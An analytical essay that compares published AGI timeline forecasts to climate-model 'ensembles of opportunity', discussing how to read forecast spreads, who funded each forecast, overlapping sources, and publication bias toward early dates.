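# Published AI forecasts as an ensemble of opportunity: what a collection of forecasts nobody designed can and cannot show

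## What climate scientists mean by an ensemble of opportunity

An ensemble of opportunity is a set of models or forecasts gathered from whatever already existed, without a plan for what to include or random sampling. The phrase comes from climate science. Research centres around the world build their own climate models, and since the 1990s they have pooled the results so that others can compare them. The results span a range of future warming, but climate scientists warn against treating that range as a measure of uncertainty about the future, because nobody chose the models to represent that uncertainty.

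Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) accumulate in much the same way. Academics survey researchers, non-profits publish models, individuals announce dates, and eventually someone collects the results and reports a middle value and a range. Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, though each forecaster defines it differently. If ten forecasts of AGI fall between 2028 and 2045, whether it is reasonable to treat the years in that range as likely and the years outside it as unlikely depends on how those ten forecasts came to be on the list.

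### How the collection of climate models came about

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes, called grid cells, and calculates step by step how heat, air and water move between them. Part of the calculation uses established physical laws, such as the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. Other processes are too small for the grid to represent directly. A cloud, for instance, is usually far smaller than a grid cell, so modellers use a parametrization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in the cell from large-scale quantities such as temperature and humidity. The constants in such formulas are the model's parameters, and observations often constrain them only loosely.

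Doubt about the right values of these constants is parameter uncertainty. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which processes a model should contain and which equations should describe them. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) explains that varying a single model's parameters, however widely, can hardly capture structural uncertainty, because every run keeps the same basic design. Testing whether a result is an accident of one design requires models with other designs, which exist only where other groups have built them.

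Climate scientists therefore pool results from different models. In 1990 the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project set a standard experiment for models of the atmosphere, and the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) later did the same for models that combine the atmosphere and ocean. Its third phase, CMIP3, supplied the projections for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) count 23 models in CMIP3, from 16 institutions in 11 countries.

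The organisers of such a project ask for results from anyone willing to contribute, so the archive contains the modelling groups that had the interest, money and computing power to do the runs. Tebaldi and Knutti conclude that the sampling is "neither systematic nor random". A systematic sample would cover the plausible designs according to some rule, and a random sample would let a statistician estimate how far it is likely to differ from the population it was drawn from. Because the sample is neither, the distribution of the models is arbitrary. The next round of CMIP may attract a different mix of groups and produce a different range even if nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

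The models also tend to be best guesses. Most groups sent CMIP3 only the model they considered their best, so Knutti and colleagues describe the set as a collection of carefully configured best estimates. It was not an attempt to sample all possible models. Modellers also tend to work towards a single version. A group builds each version on the last one and changes a parameter only where there is an obvious need. Once its members are satisfied, they rarely look for a second set of parameters that fits the observations equally well but projects a different future. Part of the reason is that a group often has the resources for only a few, or a few tens, of intermediate versions of a full model before it has to settle on one.

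The phrase was already in common use by 2007. Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model*, remark that people sometimes use it "pejoratively". They themselves complain that the modelling community makes no premeditated effort to cover the relevant uncertainties, and they doubt that anyone could design a multi-model ensemble that did. In 2012 Stephenson, Collins and colleagues, in *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change*, wrote instead of "samples of opportunity", which emphasizes the statistical defect.

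None of these critics wants to stop pooling models. Combinations of models have outperformed single ones in forecasts of malaria, crop yields and El Niño, and an equally weighted average of climate models usually matches the observed climate better than any single model. These results are grounds for some trust in the average, but not in the range around it.

### A range that shrank because fewer models ran

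CMIP3 contains an example of what can go wrong. Since nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit, modellers run their models under several assumed futures, or emission scenarios. Three of the scenarios in CMIP3 are B1 (low emissions), A1B (medium) and A2 (high). Knutti and colleagues plotted the average warming under each scenario with a band of one standard deviation around it. In 2100, the band for A2 was narrower than the bands for the two lower scenarios, so the models' projections appeared to agree most under the scenario with the most warming.

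The band should be wider for high emissions, not narrower. If one model warms 50% more than another for a given amount of carbon dioxide, the gap between them in degrees should grow as carbon dioxide increases. The band was narrower for A2 because fewer models had run that scenario. Knutti, Allen and colleagues had already checked this in 2008 in *A Review of Uncertainties in Global Temperature Projections over the Twenty-First Century*. Among the models that had run both A2 and B1, the spread was larger for A2, as expected.

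Suppose five models project warming of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 °C under low emissions, and each projects one and a half times as much under high emissions. If all five run both scenarios, the range is 2.0 °C wide for low emissions and 3.0 °C wide for high. But if the groups with the coolest and warmest models run out of computing time before they get to the high scenario, the remaining three models give 2.25, 3.0 and 3.75 °C. That range is only 1.5 °C wide, so the high scenario looks better understood than the low one, but only because two models are missing from it.

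AI forecasts can produce the same illusion when different people answer different questions. Twelve forecasters might publish a date for AGI, and only five of them, all with middling views, might also give a date for systems that far exceed human ability. The second set of dates could easily be closer together, even though the second event is further off and harder to think about. The remedy from climate science also works here, and it takes little effort to compare spreads only among forecasters who answered both questions.

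### Three readings of a spread

The spread of an ensemble is the range or variance of its members' central estimates. To infer anything about the world from that spread, one has to assume something about how the members relate to the truth, and most disagreements about ensembles are about that assumption. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, name the two assumptions that statisticians have mainly used.

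The first is "truth plus error". Each member *i* gives *X*ᵢ = *T* + *e*ᵢ, where *T* is the truth and the errors *e*ᵢ are independent, average out to zero and have standard deviation σ. The average of *N* members then misses the truth by about σ/√*N*, so adding members always makes it more precise. Surveyors treat repeated measurements of the same distance this way.

The second reading treats members and truth as "exchangeable", meaning that the real outcome is one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. In 2001 Räisänen and Palmer applied this idea to 17 climate models by taking the probability of a given amount of warming to be the fraction of models that reached it. Under this reading, additional members improve the estimate of the distribution but don't narrow it. If the average and the spread both come from the sample, the uncertainty about the outcome is roughly σ√(1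 + 1/*N*), where σ is the standard deviation of the distribution and *N* is the number of members, so it never falls below σ.

The choice greatly affects the uncertainty. For example, sixteen forecasts of the year of some event might have an average of 2040 and a standard deviation of eight years. Treating them as truth plus error puts the event within about two years of 2040 (8/√16), while treating them as exchangeable draws leaves an uncertainty of about 8.2 years.

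Sansom and colleagues find neither reading entirely satisfactory. The truth-plus-error reading implies that adding models could make an estimate as precise as one liked, which cannot be right when the models share errors, because shared errors do not cancel. The exchangeable reading treats the Earth as just another computer model, but the real climate contains processes that every model leaves out. Knutti and colleagues call the choice a somewhat philosophical question about whether one is trying to estimate the signal that all the models have in common or the path that the climate will actually take. Someone who has to plan around the outcome surely needs an estimate of the actual path.

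Practical methods have these assumptions built in, sometimes without much notice to the reader. One influential scheme gives extra weight to models that reproduce the present climate well and to models that lie close to the consensus. Tebaldi and Knutti compared its results with a plain count of the same model runs. For winter warming of more than 3 °C around the Mediterranean by the end of the century, the plain count gives a probability of 33% and the weighted scheme gives 1%. For summer warming of more than 4 °C in western North America, the figures are 38% and 100%. Giving extra weight to the consensus makes sense if agreement is a sign of truth, but critics replied that the agreement might come from inbreeding among the models. The scheme's developers later set about removing that criterion. In its 2001 report, the IPCC had left out two models altogether because they warmed so much.

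On the third reading, the spread is a minimum range of uncertainty. A summary should not exclude any outcome inside it, because some credible model produces that outcome. Outcomes outside it remain possible, but the ensemble gives no probability for them. Sansom and colleagues express a similar idea by multiplying the spread of the models by a factor κ (kappa) of at least 1, to allow for errors common to all models and for processes that none of them contains. Setting κ to 1 gives the exchangeable reading, and a larger value widens the range. No data from the future exist to determine κ, so a person has to choose it and defend the choice.

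Climate scientists have largely been cautious about what such an ensemble can show. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argues that the spread most likely underestimates the real uncertainty because the models resemble each other and share defects. The IPCC acted on a similar view in its 2007 report. Its experts judged that warming would likely fall between 40% below and 60% above the model average, and they based that lopsided range on several kinds of evidence besides the models. *Modelling Complexity* (2011) objects to the textbook habit of treating the mean as an approximation to the truth and the standard deviation as the uncertainty, because this assumes a probabilistic sample that nobody has drawn. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) still describes combining climate models into a single projection as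 an unresolved problem.

### The case of climate sensitivity

The best-known argument for the minimum reading concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. This number results from the feedbacks in a model, most of them in the atmosphere, and modellers do not usually tune it. In the full-scale models available to Tebaldi and Knutti, it ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5 °C.

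Other researchers had estimated sensitivity by using simpler models, or many variants of one model, to find which values were compatible with the observed surface and ocean warming, the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation, and traces of past climates. Most of these studies found a substantial probability that sensitivity exceeded 4.5 °C, and some did not rule out 6 °C or more. No full-scale model in the multi-model ensembles came close to such values. Tebaldi and Knutti inferred that the models probably covered "a minimum rather than the full range of uncertainty".

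Years of work on the models had not changed the range much either. The standard deviation of sensitivity across models was 0.78 °C in CMIP1, 0.92 °C in CMIP2 and 0.69 °C in CMIP3, and Knutti and colleagues do not regard the last drop as statistically significant. The newer models probably took at least a hundred times as much computation and reproduced the present climate considerably better, but their projections of the future did not agree much better.

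The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Values of 6 °C and above, which had seemed possible in 2007, now looked unlikely. But the range across models had widened. In CMIP6, the generation of models that fed into the 2021 report, sensitivities ran from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, so the hottest models were now above the IPCC's very likely range. The IPCC therefore combined the model projections with observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity, rather than relying on the raw spread of the models.

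So the spread of an ensemble of opportunity is not necessarily a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. In 2007 it looked too narrow at the top, and by 2021 it was too wide there. The episode shows that the width of the spread and the width of the uncertainty can change independently, even in opposite directions. Treating the spread as a minimum is a sensible default when the members are best guesses and nobody has looked for the extremes. Independent evidence about the extremes is a better guide than this default, and it may narrow the range as well as widen it.

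### Forecasts of AI as an ensemble

A list of AI forecasts usually mixes several kinds of work. In an expert survey, the organisers ask many researchers the same questions and report how the answers are distributed. On a forecasting platform, volunteers give probabilities for a precisely worded question and revise them as news comes in, and the platform's operators combine the results. A trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. For example, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A forecaster can use the growth of that number to calculate when it would reach a month or a year. To make an explicit model, a forecaster writes down how quantities such as computing power and research effort affect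 progress, puts a range on each, and runs a simulation many times. A scenario describes one course of events in detail. In an individual judgement, someone such as a scientist or a chief executive names a date, with or without reasons. These kinds overlap, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. It came with explicit models of when its main events would happen, and one of those models relied on METR's trend.

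Some of these items are themselves systematic samples. A survey, for instance, can have a stated rule for whom to invite. But a collection made up of that survey, a scenario, two models and a chief executive's remark has no rule for what to include.

Published AI forecasts closely resemble climate models in several respects. Building a detailed quantitative model of AI progress takes months of skilled work, so few groups do it, and those that do have both the interest and the money. They also publish best guesses. In an online discussion of the *AI 2027* timelines model, a critic asked why its builders had not shown how the results changed when they varied the main assumptions. One of the builders agreed that in an ideal world they would have run more tests of that kind, but said the tests would have taken a lot longer and would probably have led to similar conclusions. The critic did not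 accept that the conclusions would have been similar. Climate modellers face much the same constraint on time, which is why hardly anyone explores the alternatives to a finished climate model.

Neither climate scientists nor AI forecasters can check their important forecasts in time to use the results. Nobody can test a projection of the climate in 2100 before 2100, and Tebaldi and Knutti point out that even waiting would not settle it, because actual emissions will not have closely followed any of the assumed scenarios and a single outcome cannot confirm or refute a probability. Similarly, people who have to make policy today cannot wait to see whether a forecast of AGI in 2040 is right. AI forecasters have one advantage, which is that they can check many of their shorter-range predictions within a year or two.

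The comparison fails first on physics. Climate models deserve some trust before anyone compares them with data, because conservation laws constrain them all and because modellers can trace many results to processes they understand. Knutti and colleagues list these reasons first, and add evidence from past climates very different from today's. No comparable laws tie investment in computing to the abilities of AI systems. This point came up in the same discussion of *AI 2027*. The critic objected that its builders had chosen important parameters by intuition, and asked readers to imagine climate researchers who let the effect of carbon explode in 2028 because of a loose analogy. The author answered that climate is "fundamentally more amenable to grounded quantitative modeling than AGI forecasting". The author also said, while claiming no expertise in climate science, that even there researchers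 seemed to disagree substantially over parameters, and defended intuitive estimates as common and often useful in fields such as intelligence analysis. Another participant doubted that this defence extends to AGI forecasting, since people who forecast unprecedented events get little feedback to correct their intuitions.

The author's reply is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone summarising forecasts. Climate scientists do not treat the spread of their models as a measure of uncertainty, even though they have conservation laws and a long observational record to work from. A collection of AI forecasts has less to support it, so there is even less reason to read its spread that way.

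AI forecasters also predict different events, whereas every model in CMIP3 calculates global surface temperature, and a given comparison uses the same years and emissions for each model. One AI forecaster predicts when a system will first be able to replace a remote worker, another when a system will first outperform the best programmers, and a third when machines will be able to do every job more cheaply than people. One chart may show all three dates under the heading "AGI". Part of the spread then comes from different definitions, and it would remain even if the forecasters agreed completely about the future.

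The last difference is that AI forecasts can affect the events they predict. A published date for AGI may attract investors and bring AGI sooner, or alarm a government into slowing development. Climate projections have this problem too, and Tebaldi and Knutti count the audience's reactions among the reasons why a perfect climate forecast will probably never exist. But climate scientists limit the problem by treating emissions as a human choice, assuming a scenario, and asking only how the atmosphere would respond. The result is a forecast conditional on that scenario.

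Climate scientists learned to separate uncertainty about emissions from uncertainty about the climate's response partly from the bad example of the IPCC's 2001 report, which combined them in a single range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C for warming by 2100. Knutti and colleagues complained in their 2008 review that nobody could tell how much each contributed. A list of AGI dates has the same flaw if some forecasters assume that nobody will slow AI development and others allow for the chance that somebody will.

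## List the published forecasts and record who made and paid for them

A list of only names and years hides such differences. Anyone who compiles AI forecasts should state a rule for which ones to include, then record who made each forecast, who employed the maker, who paid for the work, the method, the date, the event being forecast, and the central estimate. This is clerical work, but it can make a collection of forecasts look quite different.

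### Ten forecasts in a 2023 review

In 2023 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed ten influential forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models, and the other five are judgements by individuals or groups, who may have drawn on models. Eight Epoch staff members weighted the forecasts within each set of five by how much they trusted them. In the table, the median is the year by which a forecast gives a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI will have arrived.

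| Forecast | Kind | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight in its group | From Open Philanthropy staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors (Cotra) | Model | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | Model | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Insights-based model | Model | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 | |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 | |
| Phase transitions | Model | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 | |
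| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 | |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Judgement | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 | |
| Samotsvety forecasting team | Judgement | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 | |
| Ajeya Cotra, personal | Judgement | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Holden Karnofsky, personal | Judgement | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 | Yes |

The two models with the most weight work very differently. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model ("bio anchors") starts from the amount of computation it took to produce general intelligence in nature. One anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution did to produce the brain. The resulting estimates of the computation needed to train a comparable machine range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra weights the anchors and then estimates when somebody could afford that much computation as hardware gets cheaper,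 algorithms become more efficient and budgets grow.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors approach leaves out nearly all of that. Davidson treats AI research as a series of attempts, all of which have failed so far. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. That makes the chance 1/2 before anybody has tried, which is far too high for AI in 1956. Davidson therefore generalises the rule to allow a much lower chance on the first attempt. If that chance were 1/300 and each year counted as one attempt, the chance after 64 years of failure would be 1/364 for the next year. The answer depends on when the attempts began and what counts as one, and Davidson varies both.

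Epoch combined each group separately. For the models it took a weighted average of the probabilities, reasoning that a model's weight can represent the chance that its assumptions are right. For the judgements, which are supposed to take everything into account already, it used a weighted geometric mean of the odds. The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. Epoch warned readers to treat both with great caution, and its own table shows how much the models' result depends on whose weights are used. With the average weights, the five models together give a chance of about 29% by 2050. (Epoch's figure, from curves it fitted to each forecast, is 27%.) One staff member's weights would give 41%, and another's 16%.

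Epoch included a forecast only if someone had explained it in some detail and it could easily be summarized in probabilities. Epoch notes that this excluded Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which he had explained less fully, and David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential piece without an explicit forecast. The rule is reasonable, but it narrowed the range of forecasts. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 by December 2022, twelve years earlier than the earliest median in Epoch's table, 2039.

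The table also includes a forecast of whole brain emulation rather than transformative AI. It estimates when people could simulate an entire human brain on a computer, which is one conceivable route to transformative AI but not a necessary one. Epoch suggested reading the estimate as an upper bound in case other methods fail, but also pointed out problems with that reading.

Open Philanthropy, in the last column, is a grant-making organisation that became Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to grant-makers posted on an online forum, calls it by far the biggest funder of AI safety work. Cotra developed bio anchors for Open Philanthropy, according to a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Davidson says in *Semi-informative priors over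 AI timelines* (2021) that he wrote the report to inform Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI. His Lawfare author page, *Tom Davidson*, lists him as a former senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives when he published his dates.

Four of the ten forecasts came from the staff of one organisation, Open Philanthropy. Those four carried 0.78 of the weight among the model-based forecasts and 0.29 among the judgement-based ones. The reviewers were also connected to Open Philanthropy, since their organisation, Epoch, reported in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had given it $1.96 million.

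None of this shows that the four forecasts lean the same way, and the two models clearly don't. Removing bio anchors and reweighting the rest lowers the combined chance by 2050 from 29% to 11%, while removing Davidson's model instead raises it to 36%. The average was sensitive to Open Philanthropy's work because its staff had built the two models that the reviewers trusted most.

### An inventory for late 2026

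A looser rule than Epoch's seems better for a current list. The table below includes a forecast if it has a named maker, concerns an identifiable event, and gives a date, a range or at least an order of magnitude such as "decades". Accepting estimates in words as well as numbers lets the table include some sceptics who would otherwise be left out. Each maker has one entry per question, and older forecasts are included with their dates because people still cite them.

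The two entries from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced *AI 2027*, are its figures for January 2026, which it has since updated. Sarma and colleagues report the figures for AI Impacts, the takeoff model, Dario Amodei, Yann LeCun and Maximilian Negele's group. They also discuss Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* as a leading statement of the view that economic change will be slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, published its dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The Metaculus date comes from the site's question list in July 2026. OpenAI gave its target in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

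| Forecast | Employer or host, and funder | Method and date | Event | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; Survival and Flourishing Fund and a major individual donor | Judgement informed by a model, January 2026 | AI at least equal to the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | As above | As above | As above | January 2035 |
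| Expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute; Coefficient Giving | Survey, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | As above | As above | As above | 2047, on the same condition |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI Impacts; none found | Survey, 2023, in a journal in 2025 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
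| Metaculus users | Metaculus; none found | Forecasting platform, July 2026 | First general AI system, by the platform's criteria | October 2032 |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI; mainly Coefficient Giving | Model, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2033 |
| Davidson's takeoff model with newer data | Open Philanthropy (original model); none found for the update | Model, 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, an AI developer | Judgement, January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | 2027 to 2028 |
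| OpenAI | OpenAI, an AI developer | Company target, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Yann LeCun | Meta, an AI developer, at the time | Judgement, October 2024 | Human-level AI | "several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer |
| Negele and colleagues | RAND (publisher); none found | Policy review, 2025 | AGI | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Knight First Amendment Institute (publisher); none found | Essay, 2025 | Transformation of the economy | Decades; no year |

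"None found" means that no disclosure by the body itself turned up, not that nobody paid.

Academic economists are missing from the collection as a group. Sarma and colleagues explain that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists typically forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

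The event column should use the forecast maker's own words wherever possible. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Even careful reviewers can describe the same event inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues define the survey's 2047 milestone in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier.

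A forecast's central year can mislead too. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had misreported a supposed delay in its forecasts. Several had compared the old mode (the single most likely year, which was 2027) with the new median, or with the new model's output when every parameter is set to its median. These are three different statistics. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median falls well after the mode, so comparing an old mode with a new median can show a delay even if the forecast has not changed. Some articles also presented the default output on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it then used Lifland's parameters.

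A model's output can also differ from its builder's opinion. In April 2025, two versions of the project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the possibility that the model was mistaken or left something out. In January 2026, his date for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the next model's, and his date for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. The best number to record as Lifland's forecast is usually the one he says he believes.

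The record should also cover whoever compiles the list. Sarma and colleagues disclose that large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their review, which the human researchers then checked and revised. They also thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, among others, for feedback on the review, which includes forecasts or arguments from all three. They are less careful when they cite a report by Negele's group as "an independent European policy assessment" that supports the trend towards earlier dates. Their reference list gives RAND as the report's publisher, and they say that Negele's group reviewed the same evidence.

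### How much of the list traces to one funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded or published at least four of the thirteen entries: the two from the Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch's model, and Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. Metaculus may be a fifth, since Longterm Wiki mentions earlier Open Philanthropy grants to it, but that site is a second-hand source that summarises other pages. Three more entries come from AI developers or people who work at them. Coefficient Giving and AI developers together therefore account for seven or eight of the thirteen.

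Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. They total about $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the value of all donations for which the page gives an amount. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records a February 2025 award of $10.08 million to that institute over three years. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a major individual donor as its main sources. In September 2025, it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). The fund also gives to Epoch, though much less.

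Money on this scale decides which forecasts exist. The clearest case is the expert panel in the table. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a $1,071,000 grant to help create it, and without that grant the table might have no entry for 2050. Davidson wrote his first model because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon it should expect AGI. A funder with other concerns would have commissioned other work, perhaps on how slowly firms adopt new software, and a list compiled today would contain different forecasts.

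Funders' priorities also change. In a February 2026 note on its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It is keeping the fund's page online as a record until the end of the year. Eight months later, it made its largest grant yet to Epoch. If tournaments and platforms become scarcer over the next few years while trend analysis grows, the range of published dates could shift for that reason alone, much as the range of climate models can from one round of CMIP to the next.

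A funding link doesn't show that the funder gets the dates it wants, or that it wants any particular dates. Bio anchors and semi-informative priors both came from inside Open Philanthropy, but the first has a median of 2052 and the second has a median some time after 2100. Cotra and Karnofsky gave personal medians twenty years apart. In the current table, the entries linked to Coefficient Giving run from about 2030 to 2050, which covers most of the range. Such a wide spread would be unlikely if the funder were pushing a particular date.

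Removing a funder's entries gives a rough test of how much the list depends on that funder. Ten of the thirteen entries give a year or a narrow range, and the middle value of those ten is around the start of 2033. It moves to late 2031 without the four entries linked to Coefficient Giving, and to about 2034 without Anthropic's and OpenAI's. These middle values mix different events, so they aren't forecasts, but they suggest that the middle of the list doesn't depend on any single source of money. The earliest and latest dates depend more on particular sources. Both dates before 2030 come from AI developers, and without the Forecasting Research Institute's two entries, only the AI Impacts survey would be left after 2035.

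A spread of dates among forecasts paid for by one funder is weak evidence that those forecasts cover the possibilities. Cotra and Davidson disagreed about the year, but both were answering a question that mattered to the same organisation. Open Philanthropy filed its grant for the expert panel under potential risks from advanced AI, and a funder with that concern has good reason to ask when advanced AI will arrive. Shared funding more plausibly affects which questions and methods get attention than which dates the forecasts give. Comparing the dates can't reveal that effect, because every date on the list answers the chosen question.

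"One funder" is also slightly too simple. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but in 2025 it also directed more than $200 million from donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures. Epoch says that before taking on a partner it considers, among other things, full editorial independence over publishable work. That is Epoch's own account, but publishing the list of donors at least lets other people check for a pattern.

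### Forecasts from AI developers

There is more reason to suspect the developers' forecasts, because developers have a direct interest in what investors and governments believe. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms with the largest investments often predict the earliest dates, so a company's spending and its forecasts reinforce each other and aren't independent evidence. Competition may also drive the spending, since a firm that doubts AGI is near may still fear that a rival will get there first. OpenAI's entry is a target rather than a forecast, and a company may set a target earlier than the date it expects.

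However, AI developers have the best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research, in internal productivity figures and records of code changes that they keep private. Leaving their staff's forecasts off the list would remove a bias, but also some of the most relevant knowledge.

A forecaster's interests can't always be inferred from their employer. LeCun worked for a developer that was spending heavily on AI, yet he argued that the large language models at the centre of the boom could never reach human-level intelligence. He had an interest in that conclusion, because he had an alternative design of his own to promote.

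It is harder to tell whether Kokotajlo's employer influenced his forecast. His median dropped from 2029 to 2027 in late 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI. He may have seen something there, absorbed his colleagues' opinions, or reacted to the rapid progress that everyone could see that year. Leaving OpenAI did not reverse the change. He kept the 2027 median until February 2025, by which time he had left and was publicly calling for more transparency from the leading AI companies.

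Forecasters can also be influenced by people who don't pay them. Lifland's median went from 2038 to 2035 in the middle of 2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had been deliberately correcting for what he saw as a tendency for people who expect AGI soon to go into AI safety. A funding disclosure would not have revealed why his median changed, and few forecasters are this candid about their reasons.

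Commercial ties can also affect the measurements behind forecasts. Epoch has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and its diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the benchmark. Sarma and colleagues cite the episode in asking for clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties. Epoch now lists the project on its funding page.

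### When one group supplies many entries

The IPCC has had a version of this problem because many of the mitigation scenarios it assesses come from the same models. These scenarios describe how energy use, land use and emissions might change over the century. For its 2014 report, the IPCC collected published scenarios through an open call. The resulting database held 1,184 scenarios from only 31 models, an average of about 38 per model, and some models accounted for more than a hundred each.

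Many of those entries were variants from the same model. A group might run its model with every technology available, then without nuclear power, then with international action delayed until 2030, and submit all three. The IPCC warned in the report that the collection was not a random sample fit for formal uncertainty analysis, that the scenarios were not necessarily best guesses, and that many were highly correlated. For the 2022 report, modelling groups submitted more than 2,000 scenarios, 1,202 of which had enough information to assess the warming they implied. The IPCC cautioned that the scenarios do not cover all possible futures.

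Counting the scenarios in such a database can mislead, because many of them may come from the same model. Suppose 60 scenarios out of 100 include a large expansion of nuclear power. If 50 of those 60 come from a single model in which nuclear power is cheap, the count mostly measures how often one group ran its model, not how many experts expect an expansion.

There are far fewer AI forecasts, so a single prolific source matters more. The AI Futures Project alone has published two versions of its April 2025 model, another model in December 2025, and separate personal forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland, most of them for several milestones. Its record of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts has fifteen entries dated between 2018 and January 2026, with medians ranging from 2027 to 2070. A compiler who kept every published AGI date could end up with more entries from Kokotajlo than from any survey. Keeping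 one entry per maker and question reduces this imbalance but discards the record of how each maker's forecasts changed. If a compiler keeps the variants, the summary should give the number of makers next to the number of forecasts, as the IPCC did with its models and scenarios.

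## Estimate which forecasts were never published

Reporting the number of forecasters corrects for people who publish a great deal, but not for people who publish nothing. A belief about AGI gets on a list only if someone enters a field where the question comes up, settles on a date, writes it up, and attracts enough notice for a compiler to find it and accept it. If early dates get through these steps more often than late ones, the list will be skewed toward early dates even if every forecaster on it is sincere.

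AI Impacts, a research project that also surveys AI researchers, studied this problem in 2015. It used a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cite AI Impacts for the point that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

### Why early dates get published more often

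AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes five mechanisms, one of which is that people rarely state what they think everyone already believes. For example, "Homeopathy works" got more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect public opinion. Books and articles are also supposed to be surprising, so someone who forecasts an unusual date has more reason to write one. This favours both very early and very late dates, so on its own it would widen the spread of published dates without moving the middle much.

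Concern about the near future biases published forecasts only toward earlier dates. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to talk about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. This could also explain a pattern that Sarma and colleagues mention, based on limited data, that forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. If people mostly write about AGI once they think it is about two decades away, the published median will stay about two decades away, whatever people who don't publish believe.

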